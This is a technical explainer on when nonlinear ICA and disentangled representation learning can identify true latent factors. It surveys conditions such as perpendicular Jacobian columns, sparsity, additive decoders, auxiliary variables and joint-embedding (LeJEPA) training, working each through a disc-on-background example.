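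Liouville's theorem does not hold in two dimensions, where every invertible complex-analytic function is conformal. By the Riemann mapping theorem, such functions can map any region without holes onto any other, as long as neither is the whole plane. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that two factors can be recovered up to a rotation if the modeller fixes one point of the conformal map. Buchholz and colleagues do not need to fix a point and also eliminate the remaining rotation, provided that each factor lies in a bounded interval and its density there stays between two positive constants.

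When the factors are uniform on a square, the map from one set of factors to the other preserves area, because it preserves a uniform distribution. A conformal map that preserves area has λ = ±1 everywhere, so it preserves lengths and is a single rigid motion. The only rigid motions that carry a square onto itself are rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and reflections that keep or swap the axes. These are harmless because they only reorder the factors or reverse their direction.

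The state-dependent rotation is not conformal, because the first column of M is longer than the other two unless θ′ or u is zero.

### Perpendicular influences

In independent mechanism analysis, Gresele and colleagues keep only the requirement that the columns of J are perpendicular, and let their lengths vary freely. The idea comes from a common principle in causality research that separate mechanisms should not carry information about one another. Column i describes how factor i influences the picture, so the condition makes the influences perpendicular at every point.

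The rival fails for any f with this property. Perpendicular columns mean that JᵀJ is a diagonal matrix, with positive entries d₀, d₁ and d₂. The inner products between the columns of JM are the off-diagonal entries of Mᵀ(JᵀJ)M, and the two that involve s are

θ′(d₂w₁ sin θ − d₁w₂ cos θ) and θ′(d₂w₁ cos θ + d₁w₂ sin θ).

Suppose both inner products are zero but θ′ is not. Multiplying the first bracket by sin θ and the second by cos θ, then adding, gives d₂w₁ = 0. Using −cos θ and sin θ instead gives d₁w₂ = 0. So w = 0, and therefore u = 0. The rival thus loses the property wherever the angle changes with s, for every disc except u = (0, 0). When f is the identity, the two inner products are −θ′u₂ and θ′u₁, which are −0.79 and 1.57 for the example disc.

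The calculation works only if s varies continuously. If the backgrounds are only black or white, there is no derivative with respect to s, and when d₁ = d₂ the code may still turn by a different angle on each background.

Gresele and colleagues measure departures from the condition with a contrast, C_IMA, which averages

log‖c₁‖ + … + log‖c_d‖ − log(the volume that the columns span),

where cᵢ is the i-th column. This is zero only when the columns are perpendicular. As *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) explains, the contrast ignores reordering and separate rescaling of the factors, and it is positive for Darmois's solutions. With as many observed variables as factors, the reason is simple. In Darmois's construction x₁ depends only on z₁, x₂ only on z₁ and z₂, and so on, so the Jacobian is triangular. A triangular invertible matrix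 with perpendicular columns must be diagonal, which would mean that the observed variables were already unmixed.

Requiring the mixing function's Jacobian to have perpendicular columns rules out some known alternative solutions, but it does not guarantee identifiability. Suppose the data are points in a plane with a standard Gaussian distribution. Their Cartesian coordinates are independent, and so are their polar coordinates, the distance r and the angle φ. The Jacobian of the polar map has columns (cos φ, sin φ) and (−r sin φ, r cos φ), which are perpendicular. Both coordinate systems therefore satisfy the independence and perpendicularity requirements, yet each polar coordinate depends on both Cartesian ones. Buchholz and colleagues show that every smooth, rotationally symmetric distribution has the same ambiguity. They regard these cases as exceptional because the data must be exactly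 rotationally symmetric and the polar map sends every angle to the same point at r = 0.

For perpendicular columns, the researchers prove a weaker property, local identifiability. Suppose a mixing function changes smoothly over time and always keeps perpendicular columns. If we know the function completely at the start, and near the border of the factors' range at all later times, then the data determine it everywhere at every later time. This excludes the swirls, which a modeller can introduce gradually in the interior without touching the border. Another solution that no gradual change can reach might still exist, though the researchers conjecture that there is none in typical cases.

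*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves global identifiability under additional conditions. The mixing function must be real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. It must also not degenerate at the edge of the factors' range, a condition that excludes polar coordinates. The factors must either be independent, with at most one Gaussian, or fill a box, in which case they may be dependent.

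There is one more condition, and it does a lot of the work. If the directions of two models do not turn relative to each other when we change one factor at a time, they must not turn when we change several together. To see what it excludes, let x = u fill the unit square. Replace the horizontal grid lines with the gently curved lines

x₂ = c + 0.1 sin(πc) cos(πx₁),

one for each c between 0 and 1, and replace the vertical lines with the curves that cross these at right angles. The new coordinates also fill a box and have perpendicular columns, but at the centre their directions differ from the old ones by 17 degrees. Along the edges of the square they do not differ at all. Starting from a corner, then, changing one factor at a time reveals no turning, while changing both does. Without the extra condition, this grid and countless others would be valid answers whenever the factors may be dependent.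 Simon and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that structure belonging to several factors jointly would be a mechanism that belongs to none of them. That is a reasonable preference, but it is hard to say whether a camera satisfies it.

Experiments suggest that perpendicular columns help recover the factors in practice. Across 720 training runs on simulated data, invertible networks failed to find the factors without a penalty on C_IMA and came much closer with it. On 3DShapes, a set of images of simple objects, a variational autoencoder had a disentanglement score of 0.53 with diagonal noise (with a spread of 0.30 across seeds) and 0.18 with more flexible noise.

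### Why volume and smoothness are not enough

A volume-preserving map has a Jacobian with determinant 1. The determinant of M is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so if f preserves volume, f ∘ m does too. Requiring f to preserve volume therefore does not rule out the state-dependent rotation.

Buchholz and colleagues prove that requiring the mixing function to preserve volume leaves the ambiguity in place for nearly any smooth density, even when the modeller knows the distribution of the factors exactly. With two factors, setting H = p²/2 in the stirring construction moves points along the contour lines of the density p at the velocity (∂p/∂u₂, −∂p/∂u₁). This flow preserves both area and the distribution. For an isotropic Gaussian, it is a rotation whose speed depends on the radius.

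Conformal maps can be compared to solids and volume-preserving maps to fluids. Volume preservation puts one equation on the Jacobian at each point, whereas with three factors the conformal condition puts five. With more than two factors, a volume-preserving map can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other list of the same length, so even a finite set of pictures labelled with their factor values would not determine the mixing function. The data still give some information about it, because the most probable factor values must correspond to the most probable picture.

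Requiring f to be real-analytic doesn't reject the rotation of Gaussian factors either, because rotations are as smooth as any function. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, show that it helps when the factors have a density with a kink, such as the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak. Suppose that h maps one set of independent Laplace factors to another, with both mixing functions real-analytic. If ρ is the density of one factor, the rule for changing variables gives

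Σᵢ log ρ(uᵢ) − Σᵢ log ρ(hᵢ(u)) = log|det Jₕ(u)|.

The right-hand side is smooth, so the kinks on the left must cancel. The kinks in the first sum occur where some uᵢ is zero, so some output of h must also be zero exactly there. This matches each output to one factor, and comparing Taylor series then shows that h can only reorder the factors and flip their signs.

On simulated mixtures of 15 factors, Manring and Huang's networks had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.965 when the factors were Laplace and 0.514 when they were Gaussian. Cutting off the tails of the Laplace distribution at ±2, which removes about 14% of the values, lowered the score to 0.484, although the theorem still applies. They explain that on a bounded region, real-analytic functions can approximate any smooth function arbitrarily closely, including those that blend the factors. A theorem that uses an exact property to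 exclude an alternative solution therefore gives little protection when the allowed class contains close approximations of that solution.

### Sparse influences

In some systems, each observed variable depends on only a few factors. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) turns this into a condition called structural sparsity: for every factor, there is a set of observed variables that share only that factor. For example, suppose x₁ depends on u₁ and u₂, x₂ on u₂ and u₃, and x₃ on u₁ and u₃. Then x₁ and x₃ share only u₁, x₁ and x₂ share only u₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only u₃. Among all models that fit the data, the learner must choose one whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries. If the factors are independent and the Jacobian varies enough from point to point, this recovers the true factors up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each factor.

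When f is the identity, its Jacobian has 3 non-zero entries and the rival's Jacobian M has 7, so the learner rejects the rotation. It would also reject a fixed rotation of u₁ and u₂, whose Jacobian has 5. Zheng and colleagues prove that sparsity can identify even a linear mixture of Gaussian factors, which independence alone cannot do.

However, the condition must hold for the true function, and a preference for sparse models can mislead when it doesn't. Suppose the real process is x = m(s, u), whose Jacobian has 7 non-zero entries. The sparsest model that fits has only 3, and its factors are s and the rotated pair R(θ(s))u. The learner returns these instead of s and u, with no sign of the error.

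Zheng and colleagues use microphones in a safari park to show when the sparsity condition is plausible. It is plausible if the microphones are far apart and each records only a few animals, but not if they are close together and each records nearly all of them. Their main theorem also requires as many observed variables as factors. For nonlinear mixtures with more observed variables than factors, they prove only that sparsity rules out the rotated-Gaussian alternatives. In simulations, models trained with a sparsity penalty recovered the factors better than models without one, even as the number of factors grew. They also trained a network on drawings of triangles and found codes that visibly corresponded to rotation, width, height and grey level.

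### Factors that act separately

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the picture is a sum of parts, one for each factor or block of factors. With two factors, the mixing function is f(u) = f₁(u₁) + f₂(u₂). The factors may be dependent, and the region of their values can have almost any connected shape.

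The proof rests on second derivatives. Suppose that another additive model with code z fits the same pictures, so that u₁ and u₂ are functions of z. Because the second model is additive, differentiating the picture with respect to z₁ and then z₂ must give zero. By the chain rule, this means

Σᵢ [fᵢ″ (∂uᵢ/∂z₁)(∂uᵢ/∂z₂) + fᵢ′ ∂²uᵢ/∂z₁∂z₂] = 0.

Each fᵢ′ and fᵢ″ is a vector with one entry per pixel. If these four vectors are linearly independent, every coefficient must be zero. In particular, (∂uᵢ/∂z₁)(∂uᵢ/∂z₂) = 0, so each true factor responds to only one coordinate of the code. Lachapelle and colleagues call this independence requirement sufficient nonlinearity. A linear f fails it because its second derivatives are zero. Linear mixtures also remain additive when the coordinates are rotated.

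The state-dependent rotation fails the test even when f is the identity. Its mixed second derivatives with respect to s and u₁ are −θ′ sin θ and θ′ cos θ, which cannot both be zero when θ′ is non-zero.

In one experiment, two balls moved up and down in pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and the training set never showed both in the upper half, so their heights were dependent. An additive decoder scored 91.5 out of 100 on a version of the mean correlation coefficient that uses rank correlation. An unrestricted decoder with the same reconstruction error scored 70.6, about what a complete blend of two independent factors would get. In another experiment, the balls moved in two dimensions and had dependent positions, and the additive decoder scored 99.9 on a related measure, compared with 78.1 for the unrestricted one. The researchers had removed every picture in which one ball hid another, because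 an additive decoder cannot represent one object hiding another. The disc on a grey background has the same problem, since it hides the background behind it.

In *Mechanistic Independence* (ICLR 2026), Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) treat additivity as one of several ways in which factors can act separately. The strictest requires different factors to affect different pixels. A weaker condition lets the sets of pixels overlap as long as neither contains the other. Another requires every blend of the factors to give a Jacobian with more non-zero entries than the true factors do (a sparsity gap). They prove that if the true factors satisfy one of these conditions, and no factor splits into smaller parts that satisfy it among themselves, then any learned factors that also satisfy it are the true ones, up to order and changes within each factor. Some of the theorems add further technical requirements.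 The factors may be dependent, and f need not be fully invertible.

When f is the identity, the rotation violates all of these conditions. In M, for instance, the variables that u₁ affects are a subset of those that s affects. Matthes and colleagues also note that perpendicular columns do not work this way. Without assumptions about the factors' distribution, even a local isometry determines the factors only up to a linear map and a shift.

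Their weaker conditions are harder to use in training. They write that the sparsity gap is intractable to optimise, so they trained autoencoders with a substitute that penalises overlap between the factors' effects. The autoencoders recovered simulated factors when the overlap was small, but training got stuck in wrong solutions more often as the overlap grew.

### Diverse influences

Sometimes every observed variable depends on every factor. Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, cover this case by requiring the influences to be varied. Row i of the Jacobian lists how strongly each factor affects xᵢ. At every point, the rows must spread widely inside a diamond-shaped region, and in particular each factor must dominate at least two observed variables, raising one and lowering the other. This takes at least twice as many observed variables as factors, but the factors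 may be dependent. (The demand for opposite signs costs little, because one can append a negated copy of every variable to the data.)

The learner looks for the model that reconstructs the data and whose Jacobian columns span the largest volume, subject to a fixed limit on the sum of the absolute values in each row. Suppose the data are s, u₁ and u₂ together with their negatives. In the true model, the absolute values in every row sum to 1. The state-dependent rotation leaves the volume unchanged because M has determinant 1, but in the example it raises the sums for two rows to 3.12 and 1.47. The rotated model's Jacobian must be scaled down to meet the limit, which makes its volume smaller than the true model's.

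Nguyen and Fu tested the method on simulated gene activity, in which five transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) controlled 178 genes according to a published network for mice. This setting suits the assumption, because transcription factors activate some genes and repress others. The method's mean correlation coefficient was about 1, compared with 0.66 for a sparsity penalty and 0.57 for a plain autoencoder. On artificial mixtures, the R² for three factors fell from 0.90 with 40 observed variables to 0.71 with 10.

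The table compares two rotations of Gaussian u, one by an angle that changes with s and one by a fixed angle. The function f is the identity in every row except the last, where it is the identity joined with its negative.

| Restriction on f | Angle changes with s | Fixed 45° angle |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, angles or perpendicular columns preserved | rejected | admitted |
| Volume-preserving | admitted | admitted |
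| Real-analytic | admitted | admitted |
| Additive | rejected | admitted |
| Sparsest Jacobian | rejected | rejected |
| Diverse influence | rejected | rejected |

Only the last two restrictions rule out the fixed rotation, although a sufficiently nonlinear additive f would too. They rule it out because they refer to individual observed variables, which also makes them depend on how the data were recorded. For example, storing images as frequency components instead of pixels could preserve lengths and angles exactly but make a sparse Jacobian dense.

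### Can anyone check these conditions?

All of these conditions concern the true mixing function, which nobody observes on natural data. Checking the learned decoder doesn't settle whether the true function meets a condition, because training pushes the decoder to satisfy it. The polar coordinates and the curved grid also show that a decoder's Jacobian can have perpendicular columns even when the factors are wrong.

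The data can sometimes refute a condition. Measurable curvature, like a sphere's, rules out local isometry. But mild violations are easy to miss: Horan and colleagues found that their method gave an almost perfectly isometric description of points from part of a sphere. Additivity is likewise false if an additive decoder cannot reconstruct pictures with hidden objects. A good fit is much weaker evidence, because the true function may lie outside the class and still produce data that some function in the class can match, as in the sparsity example.

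Classes of mixing functions that can fit almost any data are harder to refute but offer less protection against ambiguity. Manring and Huang conclude that a practitioner "must know something substantive about the generating function". *From Core to Detail* (2026), which trains invertible networks with perpendicular columns, conjectures that such networks with independent factors cannot represent every distribution. It therefore recommends encouraging perpendicularity only through a soft penalty, so that the columns can deviate from it where the data require. This is a sensible way to fit the data, but theorems that assume exactly perpendicular columns no longer apply to the resulting model.

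Most of the evidence comes from simulations that the researchers built to satisfy their own condition, which show that the methods work when the theorems apply. Nguyen and Fu also tuned their method and the competing methods on validation data with known factors, which a user with natural data would not have.

Manring and Huang trained ten networks on the daily returns of 15 companies. The average correlation score between codes from different runs was 0.871 under a Laplace prior and 0.516 under a Gaussian one. The Laplace assumption therefore makes the answer nearly unique, but this doesn't show that the answer is correct, because ten networks with the same wrong assumption would also agree.

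The objection has less force when someone knows how the measurement works. For the disc on a grey background, we can read the rendering program. The function is not isometric, additive or structurally sparse, but the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular apart from small effects at blended edge pixels, which is enough to rule out a rotation whose angle varies smoothly with the brightness. Sound waves add in air, which is an independent reason to accept an additive model of sound. Biologists can name genes that respond mainly to one protein, which is an independent reason to accept a model with diverse influences. Nobody has a comparable description for a collection of photographs, so the choice between these conditions remains a guess, though the photographs can occasionally refute it.

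## Which assumptions about the data remove the ambiguity?

The impossibility theorem applies to independent samples from a single distribution, but many data sets have more structure. Recordings are ordered in time, pictures come with dates or captions, and an experimenter may photograph the same object twice. A rival model f ∘ m must also reproduce this structure, and each kind adds a condition on m.

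Suppose two independent Gaussian factors are recorded over two time segments. Both have variance 1 in the first segment, and their variances are 1 and 4 in the second. An encoder that rotates the factors by 45 degrees returns z₁ = 0.71(u₁ − u₂) and z₂ = 0.71(u₁ + u₂), whose covariance is half the difference between the factors' variances. In the first segment the covariance is zero, so the outputs are independent and the rotation can't be detected. In the second it is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, and since both outputs have variance 2.5, their correlation is −0.6. For a rotation by θ, the covariance in the second segment is −3 sin θ cos θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. Requiring independent outputs in both segments therefore rules out every rotation that mixes the factors.

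The argument works only if the mixing function f is the same in both segments. If someone moved the microphones between segments, the learner would have to fit a separate f to each one, and each fit would have its own ambiguity.

Two segments are not always enough to identify the factors when the mixing is nonlinear. Suppose the variances change from (1, 1) to (2, 4). The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is then ¼u₁² + ⅜u₂² plus a constant, and its contours are ellipses. In the stirring construction, let H be any function of this ratio, so that points flow along the ellipses. The flow preserves the first density by construction. It also preserves the second, which is the first multiplied by a ratio that stays constant along each path. The flow therefore mixes the factors without changing the distribution of either segment. A third segment rules out this flow if the ratio of its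 density to the first has contours that cross the ellipses, because a point cannot move along both curves at once.

### Segments with different distributions

Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2016 that enough segments of this kind determine the factors. They assume that the log-density of each factor uᵢ in segment τ is λᵢ(τ) q(uᵢ) plus a constant. For a Gaussian factor with changing variance, q(u) is −u²/2 and λᵢ(τ) is one over the variance.

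1. Let g be the inverse of f. The rule for changing variables gives the log-density of an observation in segment τ as log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(τ) q(uᵢ) + log|det J_g(x)| − log Z(τ), where J_g is the Jacobian of g and Z(τ) makes the density integrate to 1.
2. Subtract the same expression for segment 1. The Jacobian term does not depend on the segment, so it cancels, which leaves log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(uᵢ) + a constant for each segment.
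3. The left-hand side depends only on the data. Stacking the equations for all segments gives a linear system whose matrix L has one row per segment and one column per factor. If L has full column rank, the system has a unique solution for the values q(uᵢ). Any rival model that fits the data satisfies a system with the same left-hand side, so its own values of q are a linear function of the true ones.
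4. The values q(uᵢ) are independent of each other, and they are not Gaussian, because q must have an upper bound for the density to integrate to 1. Comon's theorem then removes the linear map, up to order and scale.

For Gaussian factors this recovers the squares uᵢ². Because f is invertible, the surface where uᵢ = 0 cuts the set of observations in two, so the learner can assign the signs by calling one side positive and the other negative.

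Suppose there are three segments with variances (1, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 1), and consider the picture of the disc at u = (1, 0.5). It is 0.549 times as common in the second segment as in the first, and 0.727 times as common in the third. The two equations are log 0.549 = ⅜u₂² − log 2 and log 0.727 = ⅜u₁² − log 2, and they give u₂² = 0.25 and u₁² = 1. Nothing in this calculation uses f. (With unknown variances the same equations would give two blends of the squares, and step 4 would separate them.)

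The rank condition requires at least n + 1 segments for n factors, and the variances must change somewhat independently. For example, if two factors have variances (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4) in three segments, the matrix has rank 1, and every rotation of the factors remains consistent with the data in every segment. A factor whose distribution never changes adds a column of zeros to the matrix, but Hyvärinen and Morioka note that the method can still recover the factors that change.

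Time-contrastive learning estimates the density ratios by training a network to tell which segment an observation came from. An optimal classifier must compute the log-density differences of step 2, so its last hidden layer is a linear function of the values q(uᵢ), and linear independent component analysis then separates these values. On nonlinear mixtures of 20 simulated signals, the method recovered the factors reasonably well, while a linear method, a kernel method and a denoising autoencoder all failed. Accuracy rose with the number of segments and fell as the mixing network became deeper.

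The researchers also applied it to magnetic recordings of brain activity in nine resting volunteers. The resulting features were better than those from other methods at predicting whether the same people were later hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. This is evidence that the features are useful, but it cannot show that the method recovered the true factors, because nobody knows what those are in a brain recording.

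### Order in time

Factors with the same distribution at every moment can be told apart by how they change over time. Suppose position and hue both have variance 1 throughout a film, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive values of position and 0.1 between successive values of hue. In any single frame, the outputs of the 45-degree encoder are uncorrelated. But the covariance between z₁ in one frame and z₂ in the previous frame is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, while for the true factors it is zero. Each longer time lag gives another covariance that must be zero for the true factors.

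If both factors had a correlation of 0.5 between successive frames, the lagged covariance would be zero at every angle, and Gaussian factors could again be rotated freely. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) credit Sprekeler and colleagues with a 2014 theorem that separates factors whose autocorrelations are all distinct, but object that such differences are often unrealistic. A later method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from randomly matched pairs. It can separate factors with identical statistics if their dependence over time is sufficiently non-Gaussian.

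### The general condition

A segment label and the previous observation play the same role in these arguments, and Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner replace both with a general auxiliary variable, written c here. It can be the time, a class label, a sound that accompanies an image, or the stimulus in a brain experiment. The factors must be independent of one another once c is known:

log p(u | c) = q₁(u₁, c) + … + qₙ(uₙ, c).

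The factors must be independent given c, but they need not be independent in the pooled data. Position and hue may both drift during the day and so be correlated overall, as long as they are independent at any given time. Some choices of c violate this condition. If c records whether u₁ + u₂ is positive, then among the pictures labelled positive a low u₁ implies a high u₂, so the factors are dependent given c.

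The theorem also requires c to change the factors' distributions in enough different ways. For every point y, there must be 2n + 1 values c₀, …, c₂ₙ for which the 2n vectors w(y, c₁) − w(y, c₀), …, w(y, c₂ₙ) − w(y, c₀) are linearly independent, where

w(y, c) = (q₁′, …, qₙ′, q₁″, …, qₙ″)

lists the first and second derivatives of each qᵢ(yᵢ, c) with respect to yᵢ. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner call this the assumption of variability. With ten factors it takes at least 21 values of c.

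The proof shows where the number 2n + 1 comes from. A network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, c) from pairs in which someone has shuffled the values of c. The best possible network computes log p(x | c) − log p(x), and the Jacobian cancels as before. The theorem builds the network so that its output is a sum of terms, each depending on one code coordinate and c. Differentiating with respect to two different coordinates zⱼ and zₖ makes that sum vanish and leaves

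Σᵢ [qᵢ″ (∂uᵢ/∂zⱼ)(∂uᵢ/∂zₖ) + qᵢ′ ∂²uᵢ/∂zⱼ∂zₖ] = D,

where D does not depend on c. Subtracting the equation for c₀ removes D. What is left has 2n unknowns, namely the products of first derivatives and the mixed second derivatives, and the other 2n values of c supply 2n independent equations, so every unknown is zero. Each true factor therefore responds to only one coordinate of the code. The proof for additive decoders reached the same conclusion from almost the same equation, with pixels supplying the independent equations that the values of c supply here.

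Some simple families fail the condition. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) covers exponential families, in which the auxiliary variable changes the distribution of each factor through k functions of that factor. For a Gaussian factor these functions are u when only the mean changes, u² when only the variance changes, and both when both change. The paper's basic theorem shows that the functions can be recovered up to a linear map if there are nk + 1 values of c for which an nk × nk matrix of parameter differences is invertible. Further theorems remove the linear map in most cases.

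| What c changes in Gaussian factors | Fewest values of c | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | n + 1 | A linear map |
| Variances only | n + 1 | Order and harmless changes |
| Means and variances | 2n + 1 | Order and harmless changes |

A better proof would not remove the limit in the first row. If u has mean μ(c) and variance 1 in every direction, then the rotated vector R(θ)u has mean R(θ)μ(c) and the same variance, so its coordinates are also independent for every c. The differences in log-density between values of c are linear in u, which rules out every nonlinear blend but allows the rotation.

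The 2018 and 2019 papers appear to disagree about the last row. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner remark that their condition excludes Gaussians with changing mean and variance as too simple. But their own criterion depends only on whether the derivative vectors of u and u² are proportional. These vectors, (1, 0) and (2u, 2), are not proportional, so the condition can hold, as the theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues implies.

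Khemakhem and colleagues apply their result to a variational autoencoder whose prior depends on c. The model allows noise in the observations and more observed variables than factors. They prove that training recovers the true parameters, up to the ambiguity above, if data are unlimited, the optimisation succeeds and the encoder's family of distributions contains the true posterior. Their experiments used encoders with diagonal noise, which usually violate the last requirement. With 40 segments of 1,000 samples and five factors, the model nevertheless had a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95, while a plain variational autoencoder, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the factors.

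The model also avoided a weakness of time-contrastive learning. When one observed variable alone revealed the segment, the time-contrastive classifier became accurate without unmixing the data, and its features did not match the factors. The likelihood-based model still recovered the factors because it must fit the whole distribution of x. The published paper also included a result for discrete observations, which the researchers withdrew after finding an error in the proof.

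### Paired views and interventions

A second view of the same object can serve as the auxiliary variable, as when two instruments with different mixing functions record the same event. The second view helps when it contains a slightly altered version u′ of the factors, with each factor altered separately. The factors in the first view are then independent given the second view, as the general theorem requires. If both instruments record exactly the same factors without noise, the second view does not reduce the ambiguity, because the same m can be inserted into both mixing functions. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), by Lyu and Fu, describes the two-view approach as a close relative of time-contrastive learning, and *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) develops the theory for multiple views.

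How much ambiguity a pair removes depends on how the factors were altered. Let u and u′ be standard Gaussian, with correlation ρ between uᵢ and uᵢ′ for every i. Given u′, each factor uᵢ has mean ρuᵢ′ and a fixed variance. This is the case in the first row of the table, so Gaussian pairs rule out nonlinear blends but not rotations.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Suppose an experimenter shifts where discs tend to appear and leaves the hues alone. When the log-density of pictures before the change is subtracted from the log-density after it, the Jacobian and the contribution of hue cancel. This leaves log[p_new(u₁)/p_old(u₁)], which depends only on position. If the intervention raises the mean of a standard Gaussian position by 1, the difference is u₁ − ½, so the position can be read directly from the two densities. A second intervention, on hue, recovers u₂ in the same way.

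Only the means change here. A model rotated by 45 degrees fits the same pictures, but in that model the first intervention moved both factors by 0.71, so someone who knows that the experimenter acted on only one factor can reject it. Without this knowledge, the data are the same as in the first row.

Knowledge of what the intervention changes has to be correct. If the arm that moves the disc also casts a shadow on it, the density ratio depends on both position and hue. A subtler problem arises when one factor influences another. If hue depends on position, an intervention on position leaves the distribution of hue given position unchanged, so the ratio still depends only on position. But an intervention that sets hue independently of position gives the ratio p_new(u₂)/p_old(u₂ | u₁), which depends on both factors.

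### Joint-embedding models recover one rotation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a neural network that learns from related views by predicting the code of one from the code of the other, without reconstructing the images. Prediction alone leaves a large ambiguity. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if an encoder and a predictor achieve zero error, multiplying the code by any invertible matrix and adjusting the predictor to match keeps the error at zero. LeJEPA, a recent version, has no predictor. It pulls the codes of paired views together and requires the codes over the whole data set to follow a standard Gaussian, which also prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code.

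Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this recovers Gaussian factors up to one rotation or reflection. They assume n independent standard Gaussian factors, any invertible mixing function, a code with n coordinates, and pairs related by

u′ = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every factor. Among all encoders whose code z is a standard Gaussian, the average of ‖z′ − z‖² is at least 2(1 − ρ)n, and only codes of the form z = Qu reach this minimum, where Q is a fixed orthogonal matrix.

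The proof uses a decomposition of functions of Gaussian variables into Hermite polynomials, much as one decomposes a sound into frequencies. Because the codes have a fixed variance, bringing the views together means maximising their correlation. Each coordinate of the code has a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, … of its variance. The part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ across the two views, so the coordinate as a whole has correlation

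w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

At ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinearity lowers the correlation, so the best code is linear. A linear code with a standard Gaussian distribution must be orthogonal.

One of their tests uses the spiral x = R(π‖u‖)u, which leaves the Gaussian unchanged. The raw observations therefore already satisfy the Gaussian constraint, and the distortion can be detected only from the paired views. For views that differ very slightly, the average squared distance between codes is proportional to the average sum of squared entries in the Jacobian of the map from true factors to codes. This average is 2 if the codes are the true factors and 2 + 2π², or about 21.7, if they keep the spiral. Keeping the spiral therefore makes the average squared distance about 11 times as large. The trained network undid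 the spiral, up to a rotation.

The researchers formalised all their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They assumed some classical results as axioms, including the correlation formula for Hermite polynomials, because Lean's mathematical library does not yet contain them in the required form. The computer checked the reasoning from these axioms to the theorems.

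A second theorem states that, with independent factors, stationary distributions and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every optimal code is linear in u. The researchers present this as a reversal of the classical result, Comon's theorem, in which Gaussian factors are the one case that fails. But Comon's theorem is about recovering individual factors, whereas a code z = Qu can satisfy the new theorem even if it completely mixes position and hue.

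The researchers weaken the contrast further in an appendix, where they argue that factors which share some other distribution and change in the same way should be recoverable up to a single monotonic function applied to every factor, followed by a rotation. Linear independent component analysis could then remove the rotation, but only if the transformed factors are not Gaussian. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that the uniqueness of the Gaussian also fails for factors that do not lie in a flat space, such as viewing directions and joint angles.

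The assumption that all factors have the same ρ is stricter than it looks. Suppose position has a correlation of 0.99 across the two views and hue has 0.95. The square of position then has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, higher than hue's. If the objective constrains only the variances and correlations of the code, a code that stores position and its square scores better than one that stores position and hue. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in their experiments. To prevent it, the fastest factor must change less than twice as fast as the slowest. Different speeds also exposed the 45-degree rotation in the film, so data that could identify the axes may make the method fail, unless the speeds differ only a little or the learner extracts the factors one at a time.

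In practice, neither part of the objective reaches its optimum. A third theorem bounds the average squared distance between the code and the nearest rotation of the factors by

D + (ε + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)),

where δ is the excess distance between paired codes and ε measures how far the code's covariance is from the identity. At ρ = 0.95, an excess of 0.001 contributes about 0.011 to the error. The bound grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, because nearly identical views say little about nonlinear distortion.

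On simulated mixtures, a linear function of the code predicted the factors with an R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 factors, and for 4,096 when the training batches were larger. The encoder had the same structure as the inverse of the mixing function, which made the task easier than it would be with natural data. When the researchers varied the shape of the factors' distribution, recovery was best when the distribution was Gaussian.

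A test with images of a two-jointed robot arm is more informative. R² reached 0.95 when the joint angles were drawn from the Gaussian model, but never exceeded 0.50 with pairs of frames from a trained control policy. Those recordings violate several assumptions, since the angles are not Gaussian, the joints move at different speeds and one angle wraps around at its limit. The guarantee may therefore apply poorly to the recordings engineers most often have.

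On ImageNet-X, a set of photographs with annotated factors, linear classifiers predict the factors from LeJEPA's codes with a balanced accuracy of 0.677, compared with 0.589 for DINO, another self-supervised method trained on the same images. This result is expected if LeJEPA recovers factors linearly, but better features of any kind could also produce it.

### One rotation or a different one for each state

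A single rotation Q is a mild ambiguity for many purposes. It preserves every distance between codes, and a few labelled examples can determine it for the whole data set. Klindt and colleagues prove that if a planner's cost function does not change under rotation, as with distance to a goal, the planner chooses the same actions using the code as it would using the true factors. The result also requires a correct model of how actions change the code, and their theorems do not show that training will find one.

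If a rotation depends on the state, no single linear map can undo it in every state. For example, if the code is u on black backgrounds and u rotated by 90 degrees on white ones, and both are equally common, the best single linear function of the code predicts the factors with an R² of 0.5. The near-perfect R² in the simulations is therefore evidence against rotations that vary from picture to picture, but not against a fixed rotation.

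Whether the paired views exclude a state-dependent rotation depends on how the state behaves within a pair. Let two independent factors follow the model above and let the angle differ by Δ between the two views. The average squared distance between the codes is then

4(1 − ρ cos Δ).

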